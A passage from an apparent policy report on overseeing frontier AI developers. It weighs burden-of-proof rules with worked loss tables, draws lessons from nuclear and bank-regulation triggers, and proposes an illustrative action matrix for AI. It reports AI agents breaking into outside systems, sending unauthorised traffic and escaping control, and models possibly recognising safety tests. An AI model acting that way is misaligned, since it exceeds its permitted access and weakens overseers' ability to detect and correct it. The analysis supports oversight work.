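Several evaluators therefore want to examine developers at times other than a model's release. In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) said periodic assessments of a whole company were much more promising for misalignment than tests of a single model at release. It had tried this approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. UK AISI suggests testing whenever a model in training overtakes the previous best, and again after major updates. Apollo Research argues that training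 runs should be assessed by outside specialists, who could apply what they learn at one developer to the next.

### What companies choose to report

Outsiders see much of the evidence only after a company has selected it. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on what Anthropic provided, including 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had 10 business days of access to run its own tests. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text.

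A company can also leave things out by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for break-ins by its models missed one of the four because it overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other break-ins as serious.

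*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document, reports that a classifier meant to limit help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap in its coverage for 11 months before Anthropic noticed.

Outsiders know about both problems because Anthropic disclosed them, and there is no sign that it hid either. But if a careful company can overlook a quarter of its known break-ins, an overseer shouldn't treat the absence of reported problems from a developer as strong evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

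### Studying more before intervening

One response to such weak evidence is to improve it before using it to halt anything. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives good reasons to make this the priority. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too imprecise to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Outside investigators should therefore test hypotheses as scientists do and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that other researchers could check their judgement and the industry could develop common safety standards.

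Cotra thinks companies should keep slowing down where safety requires it, and does not want everyone to wait until the science improves. Someone who opposed any intervention until then would go further than Cotra and leave the burden of proof with the overseer, so a model would go on sale unless somebody could show that it was too dangerous.

If that default is wrong, a dangerous model is released and society loses 1,000 units. In the example, this happens with two models in every hundred, an average loss of 20 units per model. The default also discourages developers from looking hard for danger, because anything they find could be a reason to stop them.

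More study may also leave the main question unanswered. METR had unusually deep access when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, yet much of the redacted evidence still had several plausible interpretations.

### Making the developer show that a model is safe

The other response puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear operators and other hazardous industries use the same method. The developer:

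1. states the claim, for example that a model is safe enough for its own engineers to use;
2. breaks it into smaller claims, such as that the model cannot evade monitoring;
3. gives evidence for each one;
4. explains why the smaller claims together support the main one.

A reviewer looks for gaps in the safety evidence, and doubt counts against releasing the model. Anthropic's risk report has much of this structure, but no overseer had to accept it before staff or customers could use the models.

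Setting out the argument this way shows which claims matter most. Suppose that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from hidden misalignment 60% of the time. The chance of catastrophe would then be 2% if the chance of hidden misalignment were 5%, and 4% if it were 10%. Only the first is below the 3% threshold, so the decision would depend on the evidence that hidden misalignment is rare. Part of Anthropic's evidence for this comes from tests that a model might recognise as tests, a possibility the company lists among the report's limitations.

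Under this default, the usual mistake is to delay a safe model, which causes a loss of 30 units. The table compares the average losses if no evidence is good enough to change the default.

| Probability that a model is dangerous | Release unless shown to be dangerous | Hold unless shown to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 30 |
| 2% | 20 | 30 |
| 3% | 30 | 30 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 |
| 10% | 100 | 30 |

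Putting the burden of proof on the developer leaves society 10 units worse off per model if the risk is 2%, but 20 units better off if it is 5%. The argument for requiring a safety case is therefore strongest when a new model is much more capable than the last, or when a developer has recently lost control of one. There is also an argument for requiring one at lower risks, because the developer holds most of the evidence and would have a reason to produce more if doubt delayed its launch.

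The 30 units cover only one delay. If the developer needed three delays to satisfy the reviewer, the total would be 90 units, and holding the model would make sense only if the risk were above 9%. METR's reviews suggest that repeated delays are a real danger. If Anthropic had needed to prove its conclusions with its own reports, it would probably have failed both times, even though METR thought the risk was low. With current science, requiring developers to confidently rule out misalignment might amount to a ban. Requiring a safety case to show that the risk is below a stated threshold would be demanding but more achievable.

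Anthropic moved away from a strict burden of proof when it weakened its pledge to pause unilaterally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility after the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised it in October 2026.

### Smaller steps need less evidence

An overseer rarely has to choose between releasing a model and banning it. If a step costs *c* and prevents a share *s* of the expected harm, it is worth taking when

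*p* > *c*/(*s* × *H*).

The costs and shares below are invented, apart from the full delay, but they show how much the threshold can vary:

| Step | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| More monitoring | 2 | 40% | 0.5% |
| Release to vetted customers only | 8 | 80% | 1% |
| Full delay | 30 | 100% | 3% |
| Permanent ban | 300 | 100% | 30% |

A model flagged by the test with a 60% false-alarm rate had a 2.6% risk. That is too low to justify a full delay and far too low to justify a ban, but high enough to justify either of the smaller steps.

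More testing is useful because it can change the decision. Suppose that a short delay adds 5 units of loss but lets the evaluator give each flagged model a better test, with the original 10% false-alarm rate, and that the two tests make independent mistakes. The second test would flag about 72 of the 604 flagged models, each with an 18% risk. If the overseer held those and released the rest, the average loss for a model flagged by the first test would be about 14 units, including the short delay, compared with 26 if it released all 604 immediately. An alarm too weak to justify a full delay can therefore justify a second test. The benefit would be smaller if a dangerous model could recognise both tests.

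Developers already take steps like these. Cotra notes that after the year's incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) to improve safety. Neither company had to prove that a catastrophe was likely, and both could speed up again.

A developer can widen or narrow access to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Publishing the weights should therefore require stronger evidence of safety than a limited release.

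Short delays also add up, and six of them at 5 units each would equal one full delay. The Federal Reserve waited for one examination after another with Silicon Valley Bank. To avoid doing the same, an overseer who orders another test should decide beforehand which results would change its mind.

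## Designs that tie a safety finding to a response

An overseer can decide in advance how it will respond to a safety finding. A finding or threshold that sets off a stated response is called a trigger. American regulators use triggers to oversee nuclear power plants and banks, and frontier developers have written some for themselves.

### How the nuclear action matrix works

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects commercial reactors. Since April 2000 it has rated them under its Reactor Oversight Process, which combines two kinds of evidence. Every quarter, plant operators report performance indicators, such as how often a reactor has shut down unexpectedly. NRC inspectors, two of whom work at each plant, add findings about particular faults.

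The NRC gives each result a colour. NRC's *ROP Framework* defines Green as very low safety significance, White as low to moderate, Yellow as substantial and Red as high. The number and colour of a plant's results determine its place in an "action matrix" with five main columns. The table simplifies the rules in the NRC manual *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*.

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC expects of the operator | What the NRC does |
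|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All results are Green | Fix faults through its own repair programme | Routine inspection |
| 2 | One or two White results in the same broad area of safety | Find the cause | Extra inspection of the operator's explanation |
| 3 | One Yellow result, or three White ones in the same area | Find the causes, including any weakness in safety culture | Deeper inspection and a public meeting |
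| 4 | One Red result, several Yellow ones, or serious problems that spread or persist | Hire outsiders to assess its safety culture; explain its plans to the commissioners | Plant-wide inspection and a letter recording the operator's commitments; possibly a shutdown order |
| 5 | The NRC has lost confidence that the operator can or will protect the public | Show that it is ready to restart | Shutdown order |

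If a plant's indicator returns to Green, the plant stays in its column of the matrix until it passes the extra inspection. A finding still counts while the operator appeals it. NRC staff can respond more or less strictly than the matrix prescribes, but the agency's most senior official must approve the departure, and the NRC publishes the memo explaining it.

One exception encourages operators to look for old design faults. If an operator voluntarily searches for them, finds one that routine checks would probably have missed and fixes it within a reasonable time, the NRC inspects that fault separately and does not add it to the plant's other results.

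The matrix's responses are more automatic for minor problems than for serious ones. A White finding normally brings an extra inspection. In Column 4, the NRC must write the letter of commitments but only has to consider stronger measures. The NRC must order a shutdown once a plant enters Column 5, but a plant enters that column only when the NRC judges that its performance has become unacceptable, not through a count of colours.

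Even so, the matrix gives officials less room to wait than the system it replaced. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which monitors the industry, notes in *Reactor Oversight Process* that the older system rated each reactor only about once every two years. A poor score could put a plant on a watch list, which led to little except observation. The Dresden plant in Illinois was on that list for nearly eight of the old system's last ten years.

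### Arkansas Nuclear One, from accident to recovery

The company Entergy operates two reactors at Arkansas Nuclear One. On 31 March 2013, a temporary hoist there collapsed while workers were using it to move a large part of a generator. One person died, and the falling load damaged safety equipment for both reactors.

The NRC took almost 15 months to settle on a final rating for the accident. In March 2014 it gave preliminary ratings of Red for Unit 1 and Yellow for Unit 2, and in June it made both Yellow. A single Red rating would have been enough to put Unit 1 in Column 4.

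The accident also exposed faulty flood barriers, and on 22 January 2015 the NRC gave each unit a second Yellow finding. It moved both units to Column 4 on 4 March, 41 days later. The matrix therefore led to a fairly quick response once the NRC had settled the colours, but it did little to speed up the argument about what they should be.

In early 2016 a team of 27 inspectors spent about 3,800 hours reviewing the whole site, according to Dricks (2016), an NRC spokesman. The resulting letter, NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One* (2016), concluded that the plant was operating safely but criticised Entergy for correcting known problems slowly and not investigating why its safety culture had weakened. Entergy did more of this work before the inspection ended.

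In June 2016 the NRC and Entergy agreed on 161 specific actions. Over eight quarterly visits, inspectors checked whether Entergy had completed each action and whether it had worked. Two years later the NRC told Entergy that both units would return to Column 1, according to NRC's *Briefing on Results of the Agency Action Review Meeting (AARM)* (2018).

This is a good example of a finding that led to repairs, but it can't show how much safer the matrix makes plants, because there was no similar plant outside the system for comparison and the NRC was judging its own success. Another Entergy plant, Pilgrim in Massachusetts, recovered more slowly. It entered Column 3 in 2013 after a series of unplanned shutdowns, failed the extra inspection the next year, and dropped to Column 4 after one more White finding in 2015. By June 2018 the NRC had closed only about a quarter of Pilgrim's 156 agreed actions,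 and Entergy was planning to shut the plant permanently in 2019.

One useful feature of the matrix is that several modest problems can together trigger a serious response, as they did at Pilgrim when the operator did not fix them. Pilgrim also shows that a plant can keep running in Column 4 for years.

### The hole that the colours missed

A trigger can respond only to what inspectors find. In early 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against a release of radiation. A lawmaker later told a U.S. House hearing that, until then, NRC inspectors had rated every aspect of the plant's performance Green.

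The NRC had also let Davis-Besse postpone a shutdown for crack inspections, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). GAO, the audit office of Congress, recommended a defined process for deciding when to shut down a plant. It also wanted the NRC to treat signs of a weakening safety culture as an early warning. The NRC at first disagreed with the shutdown guidance, but later wrote a process for responding to unexpected dangers and documenting its decisions about them. In 2006 it began looking more systematically for weaknesses common to several minor findings.

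That early warning may now become less sensitive. In March 2026 the NRC approved changes to its inspections. Together with changes from 2025 and others still under discussion, they would cut routine inspection hours by 38%. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the cuts by citing the improved performance of American plants and the small number of problems that some inspections find. Inspectors will also document fewer minor findings. The NRC may be right that most plants need less inspection, but it will have less evidence to help it notice if one of them gets worse.

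### Capital triggers in banking

Bank regulators had relied on their own judgement for years before Congress gave them a stricter set of triggers for action in 1991. That year GAO examined 72 cases of troubled banks and concluded that regulators should have been more forceful in 37 of them. The regulators had often identified the problem and then trusted the bank to fix it.

The new law created Prompt Corrective Action, which ties the regulator's response to a bank's capital, the cushion of owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. The statute, U.S. Code's *12 U.S.C. § 1831o*, requires regulators to act as capital falls:

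1. An undercapitalised bank must submit a plan to rebuild its capital, generally within 45 days, and limit its growth.
2. If its capital falls much further, the regulator must choose from a list of stronger measures, such as making the bank sell shares or replace its managers.
3. If the bank becomes critically undercapitalised, the regulator generally has 90 days to take control of it or document why another course would be better.

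The last stage begins when a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, according to American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels*. The law therefore sets a deadline for the decision officials are most tempted to postpone.

The results were disappointing in the next crisis. More than 300 banks failed between 2007 and mid-2011, which cost the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). American Banker reports that every failed bank that had gone through the process still caused a loss to the fund. These losses were about as large as those from failed banks that hadn't gone through it. The comparison leaves out banks that recovered after a trigger forced them to raise money, so it can't show how many failures the law prevented, but it suggests that the process often began too late to limit the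 damage.

The main reason is that capital is a lagging measure. Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets and owes depositors $92 million, so it has $8 million of capital. Its bonds then lose $10 million of market value, but accounting rules let the bank keep recording them at original cost. Its official capital ratio stays at 8%, although the bank would be $2 million short if it had to sell everything to repay depositors.

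In 1991, GAO described capital as a lagging measure. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank both had strong capital in 2022, the year before they failed, according to GAO's *After 2023 Bank Failures, Here's Our Roadmap*. GAO has asked Congress to consider additional triggers based on unsafe practices, which may appear well before losses.

The wording of a trigger also matters. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervised Signature, later told its examiners to consider escalating problems that a bank had not fixed. *Delay in taking early action against failed banks in '23* (Reg Report, 2024) quotes GAO's objection that, under this guidance, examiners would have considered escalation at Signature as early as 2019 but could still have decided against it. FDIC officials said they intended to change "consider" to "require".

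If an AI law requires a response only after harm occurs, the response comes late, as it does with the capital trigger for banks. SB 53 requires incident reports mainly after a death or injury. Failed monitoring, skipped tests and overdue repairs are closer to the unsafe practices that GAO wants regulators to act on.

### Triggers that developers write for themselves

Frontier developers have their own triggers, usually based on what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of these things:

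- find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate.

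OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest rating in its framework, and still released it in September 2026. The framework's April 2025 wording allows this if OpenAI has first set a standard for safeguards and then judged that the model meets it. The company's leaders make both decisions, although the board's Safety and Security Committee can overrule them. OpenAI did cancel another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short in alignment tests.

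A developer can also remove a trigger. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a promise not to train or release models until the company had adequate safety measures for them. According to Just Security, Anthropic largely dropped this promise on 25 February 2026. Its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

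In the Just Security article, a member of Meta's Oversight Board replies that companies enforce their own rules when it is convenient, and that AI developers need an outside body whose decisions bind them. Ayobami (2025) had already warned of this problem in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, pointing to a footnote in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy that let the company lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without adequate protection. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar clause, though OpenAI must announce any change and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

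Anthropic's reason has some merit, but in the earlier worked example, holding back a flagged model was still better for society unless a rival was very likely to cause the same harm. The argument also supports a rule that binds every developer at least as strongly as it supports dropping the rule. Ayobami draws that conclusion and thinks governments should decide whether to relax a safeguard.

Companies' triggers also differ. Ayobami notes that Meta's framework required safeguards only if a model had every ability needed for a particular disaster, while OpenAI or Anthropic might act when a model had only some of them. Two companies could test similar models and reach opposite conclusions about whether to pause.

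Ayobami would have regulators set common risk levels, each with concrete examples. One example of Level 3 is a model that can do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. A developer could not release such a model without safeguards that reduced the risk to a medium level. If a model might reach Level 4 before its next round of tests, the developer would have to add safeguards first or stop developing it. This earlier trigger avoids some of the delay built into bank capital rules, but it depends on a forecast that the developer could dispute.

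### An illustrative action matrix for AI

The matrix below is the author's own illustration, not an existing rule. It assumes a regulator with legal power to halt a model. The "lead supervisor" is the official the regulator assigns to one developer. The appeal panel consists of outside experts, chaired by a judge. The regulator would publish the name of the person in each post.

| Finding | Response | Deadline | Who decides | Appeal |
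|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer skips a safety test or risk rating that it promised | Complete it and explain the omission in writing | Explanation in 5 working days; test in 30 days | Lead supervisor | Head of the regulator, who rules within 10 days |
| AI agents send traffic outside their permitted network, or the system that monitors them fails | Cut off the agents' internet access; search older logs for the same problem | Access cut within 24 hours; search finished in 14 days | Developer's safety chief, or the lead supervisor if the safety chief does not act | Head of the regulator, who rules within 3 days |
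| Agents enter another organisation's systems without permission | Stop the test or training run; warn the other organisation; bring in outside reviewers before restarting | Stop and warn within 24 hours; review finished in 30 days | Head of the regulator | Appeal panel, which rules within 7 days |
| Outside testers get around the safeguards on a model with a critical capability | Hold the release and limit internal use to named staff until the safeguards pass a new test | Hold begins at once and lapses after 30 days unless the panel renews it | Head of the regulator | Appeal panel, which rules within 7 days, then a court |

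Each response would stay in force during an appeal, as at the NRC. The short deadlines for rulings protect the developer by limiting how long a mistaken response can last.

The second row would probably have helped before the Hugging Face breach. When OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May, they would have had to cut off the agents' internet access within a day and finish searching the logs within two weeks, even if they did not understand the traffic. Both deadlines would have fallen well before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

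The right trigger is easy to design after an accident. For the trigger to work, the engineers would also have had to record the traffic as a finding, and harmless traffic might set it off every week. This is why the response is only to cut off internet access for a few days, which fairly weak evidence can justify.

The first row would apply to the Midas Project's complaint about missing risk tiers. OpenAI would have five working days to explain where the assessments were, whether or not California's attorney general had reached a decision.

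### Replies, overrides and triage

A matrix needs several supporting rules to work, including a duty to reply in writing. When the NRC issued its first Yellow findings to Arkansas Nuclear One, it required a written response and used it to decide whether to take further action. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a written reply also helps reviewers after an accident, because they can distinguish a reasonable decision that turned out badly from a warning that somebody ignored without giving a reason.

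When an evaluator or watchdog reports a finding covered by the matrix, the regulator should also have to say within a fixed time whether it accepts the finding. Otherwise, officials could avoid every deadline by never deciding whether a finding had occurred.

Regulators also need a way to override the matrix, because any fixed rule will sometimes produce a foolish result. Publishing each override makes this power harder to abuse. For an override at the NRC, a memo must describe the plant's problems, the response the matrix prescribed, the alternative and the reasons for it. Staff must then work out why the override was necessary and whether the rules should change. An AI regulator might have to withhold details that would help an attacker, but it could still announce the override, name the person who approved it and give the general reason.

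Triage, or sorting reports by urgency, keeps minor incidents from overwhelming the staff. OpenAI told California's investigators of more than 80 losses of control, and a regulator that gave each one equal attention might take months to reach the worst. The regulator could instead send reports involving outside systems to an investigator immediately and group the others by cause.

Those groups matter because small failures can reveal a larger one. The NRC looks for a common theme when a plant has six findings with the same underlying weakness within a year. If the theme appears in three assessments in a row, the agency treats it as a separate issue. An AI regulator could do the same with brief gaps in monitoring, though no single gap would justify halting a test.

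### Staff, funding and review of the overseer

Thorough follow-up takes a lot of work. If an inspector works about 1,800 hours a year, the 3,800-hour review in Arkansas took just over two years of one person's time. Reviewing a dozen frontier developers this thoroughly every year would take about 25 full-time staff. That is roughly 70% of the 36 people in the EU AI Office's evaluation unit when enforcement began, not counting the staff needed to read incident reports and test models.

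Understaffing can make a trigger useless, because nobody checks whether the threshold has been crossed. The FDIC's New York office could not fill a dedicated team for Signature Bank, and it finished some planned reviews late or not at all, according to JD Supra's *FRB, FDIC and GAO Release Reports*. AI regulators would have to recruit from a small group of specialists whom developers also want to hire, so they would probably need to pay more than ordinary civil service salaries.

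An overseer's funding should not depend on the goodwill of the company it reviews. Meta alone funds the trust that pays for its Oversight Board, and the Just Security article calls this a vulnerability, though it finds no damage to the Board's independence so far. It suggests an industry-wide fund. New York's law already does something similar. Large developers must share the cost of the state's new office, so a developer that disliked a finding could not reduce its payment in response.

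A compulsory levy does not protect a regulator from its own government. The NRC's cuts to inspection followed an act of Congress and an executive order. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, quotes the commissioners' plan to move inspection staff into licensing work as the agency's "resource focus shifts from oversight to licensing". Legislators could guard against such cuts by setting a minimum number of inspections for each developer, which officials could lower only if they published an explanation.

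Somebody also has to check the overseer. The NRC's senior managers meet every year to review their handling of troubled plants and every override of the matrix, then brief the commissioners in public. The NRC has ordered its staff to assess the combined effect of the 2026 changes within two years of the final rules. But an agency may judge itself too leniently, as the Federal Reserve did when it rated its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank's region "Strong". An outside auditor such as GAO is better placed to find such misjudgments.

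Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an AI regulator keep a record of its decisions not to act. This is probably the most valuable record it could keep, because a reviewer could use it to find warnings that officials had quietly set aside.

### How much to leave to judgement

The best argument for fixed triggers is that officials with wide discretion often wait too long to act. GAO's 72 banking cases and Dresden's long stay on the watch list support this. Fixed triggers also shield officials from pressure, since a developer cannot claim it was singled out if every company faces the same rule.

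But developers can game a trigger. If a rule applies when a model scores above a threshold on a test, a company can train the model to score just below it, split one dangerous ability across two products or delay the test. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to game all measures "from the day they matter", and propose that the supervisor keep the raw logs and audit a sample of decisions. Choosing some tests without telling the developer in advance would also help.

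Triggers also go out of date. Bank capital was a reasonable measure when regulators worried mainly about bad loans, but it gave little warning of bank runs. A threshold based on computing power could become outdated even faster. Each trigger could therefore be set to expire after a year or two unless the regulator reviewed and renewed it.

The hardest problem is a danger that nobody foresaw. Suppose, in the earlier worked example, that a fixed rule makes the regulator act on every alarm but covers only some kinds of danger, and that the rate of false alarms stays the same. The rule does better than a supervisor who acts on only half of the alarms, as long as it misses less than about 40% of the dangerous models that the supervisor's test would catch. If unforeseen dangers make it miss more than that, the supervisor's judgement would be better, even with its delays.

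Regulators can choose more than one. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that rules move discretion to other decisions, such as how to define a threshold and whether a company has crossed it, as in the long argument over Red and Yellow in Arkansas. A deadline for classifying a finding would therefore be as important as a deadline for responding to it. If officials missed the classification deadline, the more serious classification could apply until they decided.

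The matrix could also set a minimum response and let supervisors go further. The NRC requires the same senior approval whether an override tightens or relaxes the response, but AI regulators may need to tighten controls faster than that process allows. A lead supervisor could impose a stricter response for a few days without approval, after which a more senior official would have to confirm it. Relaxing a response would need senior approval and a published reason from the start.
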